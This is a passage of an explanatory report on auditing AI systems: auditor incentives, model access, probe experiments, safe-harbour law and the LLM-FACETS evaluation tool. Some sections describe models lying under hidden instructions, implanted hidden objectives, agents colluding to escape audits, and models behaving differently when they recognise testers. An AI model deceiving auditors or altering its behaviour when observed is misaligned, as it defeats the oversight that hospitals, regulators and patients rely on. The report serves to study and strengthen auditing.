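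For two of the four kinds of fault in the model, the result is zero whatever those values are. One is an operator rewriting the logs afterwards, and the other is secret cooperation between the two agents. The model assumes that an auditor can't find either in logs that the company could have altered.

Even within the model, audits with the same overall grade can differ widely in what they detect. Those with a grade of 1 detect between 0% and 51.6% of the faults they are worst at finding. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and want auditors to publish all three scores.

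Their calculations suggest that the choice of AI can matter more than the choice of auditor. They assume that a paid outside firm reports 90% of what it catches, so replacing the internal team with one raises the 5.9% only to 8.9%. An internal team that used unrelated AI and well-protected records would find and report at least 51.6% of every kind of fault.

That comparison depends heavily on the assumption that a paid outside firm reports 90% of what it catches, which the Gujarat audits give some reason to doubt. Under the old terms, about 44% of the colleges' readings were over the legal limit, but the auditors reported only about a third as many violations. Some of those auditors probably never took the readings, so a third isn't a fair substitute for 90%. But if AI auditors behaved even somewhat like them, who paid the auditor would matter much more than Ghanem and Al-Bander's figures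 suggest.

They propose to test their model by planting known faults in AI agents and counting how many each kind of AI auditor finds. Planted faults would give researchers a true answer to compare with the auditor's report, as a second reading of the chimney did in Gujarat. The experiment would vary the auditor's AI, but researchers could also vary who hires and pays the auditor, as Duflo and colleagues did.

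## What access and resources an auditor needs

Even an auditor with no reason to be lenient needs enough access to a system to find its faults. Auditors of the most capable models usually want more access than an ordinary user has. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that these auditors might need a model's weights, the company's internal evaluations and incident reports, and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, because nobody else could audit that role's work.

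Companies resist giving auditors access, citing trade secrets and privacy. Anyone who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. Even with ordinary queries, people can work out some of a model's characteristics, extract text from its training data and train imitations, according to Goyal and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

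### The black-box debate

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors more access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading companies' models relied mainly on asking the models questions and reading their answers.

They argued that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and so may miss a rare failure that ordinary tests don't trigger. The auditor also can't examine a system's parts separately. If the triage assistant refuses to discuss overdoses, the hospital can't tell whether the model was trained to refuse or a separate filter blocked the question. The vendor could remove a filter next month. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

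With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to a question would most affect the answer, which makes the search for failures much faster. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it has dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. A compliance officer could read much of this without programming. If the documents showed that the vendor had trained the assistant on very few patients over 80, the hospital would know to test questions about those patients first.

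Companies could let auditors examine a model without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run their procedures remotely on a model they can't copy, or work in a secure room, under legal agreements like those in other audited industries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. With it, auditors can run the same test on any AI system however it was built, repeat queries easily, and get answers from the system itself rather than from a description of it. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum can be too little for some purposes, but they suggest different priorities for a legislator who can win only one concession from the companies.

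Later experiments have not settled the matter. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary query access did not. *AuditBench* (2026) points somewhat the other way. It implanted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box ones, especially those that had other models write varied questions. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, so it may have been bad at using them.

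### Trading access for queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho published experiments that compared how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model, more queries and more computing power. Their auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained on labelled examples to do one audit task. They varied the probe's access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries it could use, and its size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

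At the lowest level of access, the probe could use only the model's answer. At the next level, it could also use the numerical scores or word probabilities behind the answer. Above that, it could use the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between question and answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
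| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers made yes-or-no predictions from five numbers, one of which marked a person's group. The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes", so it runs from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the model made little difference here, cutting the probe's average error by 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

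A fairness gap is a difference in a model's answers, so an auditor needs enough test cases to measure it, and access to the model's weights would hardly help. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the triage assistant sends equal shares of men and women to the emergency department, and it actually sends about half of each. If the hospital tests 50 men and 50 women, the measured difference will typically be off by about ten percentage points through chance alone. With 5,000 of each, the typical error falls to about one point.

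In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that had received the opposite answer. It was as if the hospital had asked about one patient and the vendor had sent back the advice for another. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing (0.50 on the scale where 1 is perfect), regardless of its size or the number of queries. Seeing the score behind each answer improved the result by 0.08 on average, and seeing the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. For probes with this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

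Those averages include very weak auditors, such as probes trained on one query per model. On the other hand, the developer in the experiment cheated in a fairly crude way, by passing on the real internal calculations for the wrong input. A developer that forged the calculations themselves would be harder to catch, though Goyal and colleagues point out that faking many layers is harder than faking one answer.

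The third task used existing conversations in which a user asked whether a statement was true and the language model had hidden instructions to be honest or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model otherwise got the question right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The hidden layer nearest the answer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 conversations.

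Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible when an auditor can do equally well with less of one and more of the other. For fairness gaps, queries and computing power can largely replace access. For manipulated answers, nothing could replace access if the probe received only yes or no. Lie detection fell in between. Without hidden layers, increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17, to 0.90. With one hidden layer, the probe reached 0.92 with only 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Mistral was an exception, because enough conversations could make up for the missing layers.

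A vendor that won't give a fairness auditor access to its model's internals could offer unlimited queries instead, and the auditor would lose little. Unlimited queries would barely help an auditor who suspected forged answers. An auditor looking for lies might accept access to one hidden layer, which would reveal much less of the company's secrets than the weights would.

But probes that could spot one kind of lie were often poor at spotting others. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results on new kinds of lies worse, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to its training examples. A law requiring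 access to hidden layers would therefore not guarantee that auditors could catch lying models.

The numbers may not apply to real audits. Most of the audited models were tiny, and the charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which makes the probes look better than they typically were. The probes also could not follow up a strange answer with a better question. Probe size is a narrow measure of computing power, because it leaves out the resources needed to run an AI agent for days, or to read over a thousand long transcripts, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to.

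### What people who do not program can check

A tool that runs in a web browser gives a doctor or compliance officer mostly black-box access, though it may also show how probable each word of an answer was. That is enough to answer many of the hospital's questions. The doctors can find out how often the assistant sends stroke patients home, whether it treats men and women alike, and whether its advice changes when patients write in Portuguese. For this they mainly need enough well-chosen cases and someone who knows the right answers.

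A browser tool is much weaker against a vendor that cheats. It also won't reveal a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase, unless somebody happens to type it. In the experiment, text alone was enough to detect lies fairly well, but the best results needed thousands of conversations already labelled honest or dishonest, which no hospital has.

The hospital can check for cheating without any engineering by putting the same cases through its test account and an ordinary patient's account, then comparing the advice. The experiment did not include this check. It could reveal cheating because a vendor would have to recognise the testers to give them special treatment.

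### Models that recognise the tester

A model may also treat testers differently without its developer intending it. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports Transluce's experiments on this. The researchers mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model the user's email address. They tested 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. In each of four tasks, Claude received the same 100 or so items under every identity.

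Claude was slightly less confident with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users. On average, its confidence that it would act in a dilemma as it had just said it would was only 1.4 percentage points lower, and its confidence that it could solve a hard problem was 1.5 points lower. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10, and the share of dilemma trials in which it reasoned before replying was 4.0 percentage points higher. Unknown people with the same employers had a smaller effect in the same direction.

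Some individuals produced much larger changes in Claude's responses. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence about its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to be suspicious of borderline requests. With Emily Bender, a linguist, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment. When they tested Askell's name on 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

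An auditor probably wouldn't notice from reading a model's reasoning that its behaviour shifts depending on who the user is. The user's identity appeared in 64% of the reasoning traces from GLM-4.6, an older model, but in less than 3% of those from the latest GPT and Claude models, although their behaviour still shifted.

Even if an auditor logged in with a work address, a shift of one or two points would change few conclusions about the triage assistant. In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues also found no effect on several tasks with fairly objective answers. Whether a stroke patient needs an ambulance is arguably such a task. Their study mostly measured models' descriptions of themselves, not their performance on important work.

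However, the effect is hard to correct for because it varies by person and model. On GLM-5.2, the largest shift came from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, while Askell ranked 45th. Auditors would do better to run the same cases under several identities, including ordinary ones, and report any differences. They should also avoid mentioning their job. When the researchers described invented Anthropic employees as people who test Claude for misbehaviour, Claude's confidence fell, and for some of these employees it mentioned being evaluated in 48% of its responses.

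Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate problems. The hospital could both test rare emergencies before launch and read a sample of real conversations afterwards.

### Choosing the tests without controlling the equipment

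An auditor with good access this year may lose it next year. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence, to show who could take an evaluator's resources away. Power covers who chooses the tests and who controls the computers, data, money and models needed to run them. Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use these resources, and for how long. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the system. Independence is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish, and repeat their tests without anybody else's approval.

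They applied the framework to twelve evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025. In four, African teams led the design but did not fully control the infrastructure, and none of the four rated above "partial" for independence. One of them, IrokoBench, relied on short-term computing credits from five sources. Only two projects rated "high", and both had modest resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant for about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips, and a South African team used its university's hardware, some rented cloud computing and volunteers.

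That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is partly built into their definitions, because independence includes being able to run and repeat tests. Their coding rules strengthen that link by defining "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a team in that position could hardly have scored higher.

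They examined who did which job in three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the second, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, Kenya designed new tests about fraud and phishing, but the reports credit the lead institute with running them. The AI models that scored the answers in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyans were well placed to spot scoring mistakes, but they didn't control the scoring system.

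Poverty doesn't fully explain this division of work, since Canada has no documented role in running models either. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the reports may leave out some of what they did. Equipment isn't always the obstacle either. A Barcelona team used a single consumer-grade graphics card to test fetal ultrasound software on scans from hospitals in five African countries. The African co-authors were credited with collecting images.

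The hospital could end up in Kenya's position if its doctors wrote the test cases and the vendor ran them. Even if the doctors ran the tests themselves on a free trial account, the vendor could close the account after a bad result. The contract should give the hospital the right to keep testing, and the hospital should keep its own copies of the cases and answers.

### Legal protection for outside testers

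Testers without a contract may be banned or even sued. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* describes terms of service at leading AI companies that prohibited outside safety research, exposing researchers to both risks. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

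Many companies already protected people who reported security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. But those protections generally did not cover tests such as coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. OpenAI was a partial exception, because it extended its protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the safe harbor proposal.

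US law has a similar gap. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would not bring criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The Copyright Office has said that the federal ban on breaking digital locks does not cover common ways of testing AI. But it granted no exemption, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques may still be legally risky.

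HackerOne launched its own safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support the researchers if somebody else does. The scheme is voluntary, so it offers no protection from companies that haven't joined, and it can't bind a prosecutor. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy covers only testing meant to find a reportable vulnerability, and asks researchers to coordinate with the company before publishing. OpenAI selects and commissions its own network of outside testers. In 2026, an uninvited tester's protection therefore still depends heavily on which company's model they test.

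Researchers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that many flaws go unreported, and that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. It proposes a standard report form and a central body that would pass reports to every affected company. If the hospital's doctors found that the triage assistant misread Portuguese descriptions of chest pain because of a fault in the rented model, this body could warn other vendors whose products use the same model.

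## How an evaluation tool for people who do not program works

Even if the hospital has a login to the triage assistant and a contract that lets it run tests, its compliance officer may have to program to use the available software and may need an engineer to install it. Many evaluation services run on another company's computers, so the officer would have to send patients' messages to that company. If the results arrive as a table of abbreviations such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, the officer may also need an engineer to explain them.

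Some public institutes offer free tools, but most of these barriers remain. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot*, a testing tool from Singapore, is intended for compliance teams, among others. To install it, they need the programming language Python and a program called Git, plus Node.js if they want the web interface. They can then test a well-known model by entering an API key, a kind of password that gives software access to the model and identifies the account to bill. To test their own application on their own server, they have to write a connector, which is code that links Moonshot to the application, although the foundation has tried to keep this code short. The hospital would probably need a connector for the triage assistant.

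Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool, is even more clearly for programmers. It has a web-based viewer for results, according to the OECD's *Inspect*, but its help with writing tests comes as an extension to a code editor. A compliance officer might be able to read the results of a test someone else wrote. Large evaluations also need computers to host the models and a safe place to run untrusted code, as the institute explains in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

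### Which parts of an audit lack tools

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked at the whole range of audit tools. They collected 390, counting checklists and guidebooks as well as software, and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them. They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit:

| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Number of tools |
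|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Decide which systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards | Choose principles and criteria | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use data or models through channels the owner provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the owner's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy, fairness and so on | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present findings to other people | 2 |
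| Advocacy | Get somebody to act on the findings | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. (A table in the same paper gives slightly higher figures for most stages.)

The 184 tools for standards would help the compliance officer less than one might expect from so many. Seventy-five are statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% of the 184 include any code or data. Some interviewees found such documents too vague to use. Others complained that the checklists dealt mainly with fairness, when these interviewees also needed to assess privacy or explainability.

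The survey found no tools for managing or cleaning the data in an audit, although a government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and which to combine. Auditors often built their own tools, which the compliance officer can't do. Ojewale and colleagues recommend training for people without an engineering background and guidance on which tool suits which problem.

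The survey is somewhat dated because its search ended in September 2023, before many of today's tools for testing language models existed. It covered mostly English-language tools from Western organisations, and the researchers found many interviewees through their own professional contacts. The counts don't measure how good the tools are, and an auditor may need only one good way of presenting results.

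Japan's experience since then suggests that a graphical interface removes only part of the difficulty. The Japan AI Safety Institute released a free graphical evaluation tool in September 2025, and companies including NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft joined a task force to improve it. According to the institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), members tried the tool and found too few ready-made test sets for different uses. They wanted help making their own, and they wanted to see the reasoning behind the tool's judgements. The report adds that practitioners often lack the confidence to make a decision without clear pass marks. The members were mostly large technology companies, and a hospital would probably struggle more.

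### What LLM-FACETS offers

LLM-FACETS, a tool that Lucas and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is a more ambitious attempt to remove all these barriers. People use it in a web browser, upload their data as a file and choose measures from a menu. Somebody still has to set up its server, so the hospital's IT department would have to help at the start.

The makers designed it around three kinds of user:

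| User | The makers' example | Suggested measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expert | An engineer fixing a system that summarises legal documents | Faithfulness, two relevance scores and token probabilities | A claim-by-claim breakdown |
| Domain expert | A pharmacologist checking answers about drug interactions | Faithfulness and a panel of AI judges | A report for the technical team |
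| Compliance officer | An officer checking a patient triage assistant | Faithfulness for a whole batch of answers, and the relevance scores | A file for the regulatory record |

Faithfulness and the two relevance scores are for retrieval systems, which look up documents and use a language model to answer from them. The triage assistant would be a retrieval system if it looked up the hospital's protocols before replying.

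In LLM-FACETS, the user first chooses a model and whether to anonymise the data. The user then chooses what to find out: how confident the model was, whether its answers are supported by the sources, or whether the scoring is reliable. The tool suggests measures for that purpose and warns users who pick only one, because a second measure might expose a mistake in the first. The user then loads the data, compares the scores and can export a record of the results.

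The tool comes with four public test sets, which cover reading comprehension, invented answers and whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. None is about triage, so the hospital would have to supply its own cases and would have the same trouble as the Japanese companies.

### Which data leave the hospital

LLM-FACETS calculates some measures entirely on the user's own server. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. BERTScore compares the meanings of the two answers using a small language model on the same server. If the hospital used only these measures, no patient's message would be sent outside the hospital.

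But these measures are of limited use for triage, because "call an ambulance" and "don't call an ambulance" share most of their words. The measures also need a reference answer for every case, which a doctor would have to write.

The other measures send text to an outside AI company. Faithfulness, both relevance scores and the panel of judges rely on a language model for scoring, and token probabilities have to come from the company that runs the model. The user supplies the API key, which LLM-FACETS normally stores in the browser and sends with each request. The tool's makers say the server keeps neither the key nor the data between requests. The hospital therefore doesn't have to trust an evaluation service as well as the AI company.

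LLM-FACETS can remove identifying details before sending anything to a judge. It first looks for email addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and credit card numbers, which follow recognisable patterns. It then looks for names of people, places and organisations by one of three methods:

- a set of grammatical rules that runs on the hospital's server
- Presidio, a Microsoft tool that the hospital can also run itself and that recognises more kinds of detail in over 20 languages
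- Google's Gemini, a language model that may catch references the rules miss

The third method partly defeats the purpose, because Google has to receive the names to find them. A hospital would do better with one of the others.

The tool replaces each name with a numbered placeholder and uses the same placeholder throughout the document, so the judge can still tell that two sentences are about the same person. This can lower the word-overlap scores unless the user anonymises the reference answers in the same way. Replacing names also can't guarantee anonymity. Many people in a small town could identify a patient who writes that she broke her hip while leading Saturday's parade, even if the message contains no names.

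European hospitals must also comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under Article 28, an organisation that has another company process personal data for it must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees and bind it by contract. If LLM-FACETS and Presidio run on the hospital's own machines, no other company processes the data at that stage. The makers say that running Presidio this way satisfies the same Article 28 guarantees as letting users supply their own API keys. That is misleading, because an API key doesn't determine what the AI company may do with the text. If patients remain identifiable, the hospital needs a suitable contract with that company before the compliance officer presses the button.

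### How the faithfulness score works

Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support, from 0 to 1. Suppose a man tells the triage assistant that he has had chest pain for half an hour. The assistant retrieves the hospital's protocol, in which the instructions for such patients are to call an ambulance, not to drive, to sit down and to unlock the front door. It tells him to call an ambulance, not to drive, to sit down and to drink a glass of water, and adds that the ambulance will arrive within eight minutes.

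An AI judge splits this reply into five claims and checks each against the protocol. The protocol supports the first three but doesn't mention the water or the eight minutes, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. LLM-FACETS gets this wrong in one of its own examples, which explains a score of 0.6 as meaning that three of five claims are *un*supported. Three unsupported claims out of five would score 0.4. The software may well calculate the score correctly, but a compliance officer who learned the measure from this example could misread the results.

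The score also depends on how the judge splits the reply into claims. If it treated "call an ambulance and don't drive" as one claim, two of the four claims would be supported and the score would fall to 0.5, even though the assistant's advice would be the same. LLM-FACETS displays the individual claims, so a careful user can notice this, though probably not for thousands of replies.

A more serious problem is that faithfulness does not measure what a reply leaves out. If the assistant told the man only to sit down and not to drive, the protocol would support both claims and the reply would score a perfect 1, higher than the better reply that told him to call an ambulance.

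IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, has a measure for this problem called completeness. It is the number of accurate claims in a reply divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. If the doctors expect all four instructions in the protocol, the short reply scores 2/4, or 0.5, and the longer one 3/4, or 0.75. Somebody has to write the expected answers first. IMDA suggests testing accuracy where they exist and faithfulness where they don't.

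The two relevance scores help show where a reply went wrong. IMDA compares a retrieval system to a student in an open-book exam, who can fail by finding the wrong chapter or by misunderstanding the right one. Context relevance measures how well the system finds the right chapter. If the assistant retrieves ten sentences and four are relevant to the patient's question, the score is 0.4. For answer relevance, a language model writes questions that the reply would answer, and LLM-FACETS measures how similar they are to the patient's question.

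Context relevance has much the same weakness as faithfulness. An assistant can score 1 by retrieving one relevant sentence, even if it misses the warning that follows. To detect the missing warning, the tester needs a list of what the assistant should have found.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the triage assistant writes "see a doctor tomorrow", and the probabilities of the last three words were 0.9 for "a", 0.8 for "doctor" and 0.3 for "tomorrow". Testers often summarise such a passage by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities:

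(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.3) / 3 ≈ (−0.105 − 0.223 − 1.204) / 3 ≈ −0.51

Reversing the logarithm gives 0.6, so the passage is as probable as if every word had a probability of 0.6. This fairly reassuring figure doesn't show that the model was uncertain about "tomorrow", the one word that matters. The alternatives may have included "now".

LLM-FACETS therefore colours each token separately. Dark green means a probability of at least 0.8, light green 0.6 to 0.8, yellow 0.4 to 0.6, orange 0.2 to 0.4 and red below 0.2. "Tomorrow" would be orange and the other two words dark green, while the average of 0.6 would be light green. If the user holds the pointer over a word, the tool shows its exact log-probability and the most likely alternatives. The display is a good way to explain a technical measure to someone who has never heard of logarithms, and it might lead a doctor straight to the doubtful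 part of a reply.

A word may have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, as with "physician" and "doctor", and not because the model lacks the facts. A model can also give a high probability to advice that is wrong and dangerous, which will then appear in dark green. The makers caution against comparing colours across models, because the same probability can mean different things in different models.

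The colours may not be available. Of the companies whose models LLM-FACETS can use, its makers list only OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providing the probabilities the colours show, and the tool can't yet show them for models that run on the hospital's own computers. The hospital would also have to record the probabilities when the assistant wrote its replies, because a spreadsheet of old conversations won't normally contain them.

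### When two measures disagree

After scoring a batch of replies, LLM-FACETS calculates the correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 means they have no such relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. The tool flags any pair below 0.5 so the user can look for a mistake, such as a judge that split the claims badly.

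This is useful when both measures are supposed to capture the same thing, but LLM-FACETS also groups measures that capture different things. It treats faithfulness and context relevance as two checks on whether a reply is factual. Suppose four replies score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for faithfulness, and 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 for context relevance. The correlation is about −0.43, so the tool would raise a warning, but both measures may be right. The first reply may have made good use of the one relevant passage among many irrelevant ones. A compliance officer could waste time looking for a mistake that isn't there.

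A high correlation can be misleading too. If one measure gives three replies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the correlation is a perfect 1. But with a pass mark of 0.6, the first measure passes all three replies and the second fails them all, so the user should look at the scores as well as the correlation.

### The compliance officer's audit

The makers illustrate LLM-FACETS with a case much like the hospital's. A compliance officer who can't program has to certify that a triage assistant does not make up medical information. The officer chooses to measure faithfulness and context relevance, uploads a file of patients' questions and the assistant's replies, and looks for claims that the clinical protocol doesn't support. The officer then exports the scores and the judge's reasoning for the regulatory record, and sends the assistant back to the development team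 if it invented too many claims.

This would be better than asking the vendor whether the assistant is safe. The officer would have a list of specific sentences to question, and could show the hospital's board where each one came from. But the example has several problems, beginning with privacy. The makers say the officer protects patients through the tool's "zero-transmission architecture". That is true when the tool searches the uploaded file, but both of the officer's measures send text to an outside model. The officer would have to switch on anonymisation, which the example doesn't mention, and check that the hospital's contracts allow the transfer.

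The uploaded file also seems to lack the passages that the assistant retrieved. It contains questions and replies, but the judge needs the passages to check whether they support a reply. The vendor probably has them in its logs, so the officer may have to ask the development team for them, although the makers stress that the officer works "without reliance on the development team". The hospital could avoid this by giving the judge the hospital's protocol instead. This would show whether the replies follow the protocol, which is arguably the more important question, but not whether the assistant retrieved the right part of it.

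Even with the right passages, a high score doesn't show that the advice is good. If the hospital had forgotten to replace an old protocol that told some stroke patients to wait until morning, a reply repeating that advice would score 1. IMDA advises organisations to keep the documents a system uses current and accurate. The compliance officer could check the protocol's date, but a doctor would have to check its contents.

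The makers' example with the pharmacologist partly avoids this problem. The pharmacologist uploads clinical questions with reference answers and writes a rubric that emphasises medical accuracy. Several AI judges then score the replies, and the pharmacologist reads the judges' reasoning where they strongly disagree. A reply that recommends an out-of-date protocol can't earn full marks if the reference answers are right. The standard comes from someone who knows the subject, though how far to trust the AI judges is a separate question.

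The officer also needs a pass mark. The example includes a "required" faithfulness threshold without specifying the number or who requires it. Elsewhere the makers suggest 0.85 as a possible target for the engineer, and the tool's dashboard marks scores below 0.7 as an elevated risk. Neither figure comes from evidence about patients. Two hospitals using the same tool could reach opposite decisions about an assistant that scored 0.8.

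IMDA doesn't think a universal pass mark is possible, because a medical assistant needs to be more accurate than a chatbot that answers general enquiries. It wants each organisation to set its own mark before testing, so that nobody changes it to suit the results. The organisation can revise the mark later if it has a good reason, such as a new safeguard. Setting the mark early would also help the compliance officer stand up to the manager who signed the contract.

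An average can't be the only pass mark. Suppose 95 of 100 replies score 1 for faithfulness and the other five, which are entirely invented, score 0. The average is 0.95, which is above 0.85, even though five patients have received made-up medical advice. IMDA recommends "hard gates", limits that a system must not break however well it does elsewhere. Its example is Litmus, a service that tests the Singapore government's chatbots. Litmus normally requires 95% of replies to be safe, but a single piece of harmful specialised advice calls for an investigation. The hospital's doctors could draw up a similar list of mistakes that would block the assistant, whatever its average.

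Finally, the officer exports a record with the score for each reply, the settings and the AI judges' reasoning. This is much better than a single percentage in a brochure, because another person can read the reasoning and object to it. But the record is an ordinary text or spreadsheet file, so anyone who handles it could change a score. To guard against this, the hospital could give a copy to someone outside the department as soon as the test ends. A second auditor may not be able to reproduce the scores a year later if the AI company has retired the model that did the judging.

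### What the makers have tested

The makers ran 267 tests of their software. They compared its BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore results with those of established Python programs, and the results differed by less than 0.00001. These measures always give the same result for the same text, so the close match is good evidence that the makers programmed them correctly.

There is no established program to compare the AI-judged measures against, so the makers instead ran them five times with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and found that the standard deviation of the scores stayed below 0.05. The scores were fairly repeatable with that judge, but an assistant whose true average was close to the pass mark might still pass one day and fail the next, especially if the officer tested only a few replies. Other judges might be more or less consistent.

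Neither result shows that a high score means good medical advice. A score can be repeatable and still wrong, like the reading from a bathroom scale that is always five kilos too low. The makers do not report two tests that could help show whether faithfulness scores are valid. One is to have doctors mark several hundred replies, then check whether the AI judge finds the same unsupported claims. The other is to check whether assistants with higher scores make fewer dangerous mistakes.

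LLM-FACETS doesn't measure bias or toxicity, as its makers acknowledge. The triage assistant could consistently recommend more urgent care for men than for women, and each reply might still be faithful to some passage in the protocol. To notice the pattern, the hospital would need another tool or a simple count of recommendations by sex. The Japanese tool is broader because it follows a guide that covers both harmful output and fairness. Programmers could add such measures to LLM-FACETS without rebuilding the rest, but a compliance officer who doesn't program could not.

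Scriptor Artis, a French company, paid for the work and carried it out with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology. Two of the five researchers have ties to the company, which also develops Devana, an AI platform that LLM-FACETS users can choose as a model provider. The researchers disclose this and say that their method is independent of any commercial product. The conflict seems modest, since users can choose among about ten providers and the paper doesn't rank them. But the company has an interest in people finding the tool useful, and nobody has yet tested whether they do.

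The makers based the design on earlier research about how people use such software, and the three users in their examples are imaginary. They did no formal study with domain experts or compliance officers, so they can't say whether a real officer would choose suitable measures, notice that the file lacked the retrieved passages, or understand a warning about correlation. They call such a study an important next step.

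## Can people without engineering skills find real faults?

Nobody has yet studied doctors or compliance officers using LLM-FACETS, but researchers have tested other auditing tools with people who have little or no technical training. Supporters of user auditing cite this research to claim that non-engineers can find some faults, that they find faults engineers miss, and that they can certify a system as acceptable. To approve the triage assistant without an engineer's help, the hospital's compliance officer would need not only to find some faults but also to be right that no serious ones remain.

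### Faults that users found by themselves

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping tended to keep white faces and women in view. Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that Twitter had apparently tested the algorithm for racial and gender bias before launch and found none. In 2021, the company ran a "bias bounty", a public contest to find more faults in the same algorithm, and some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

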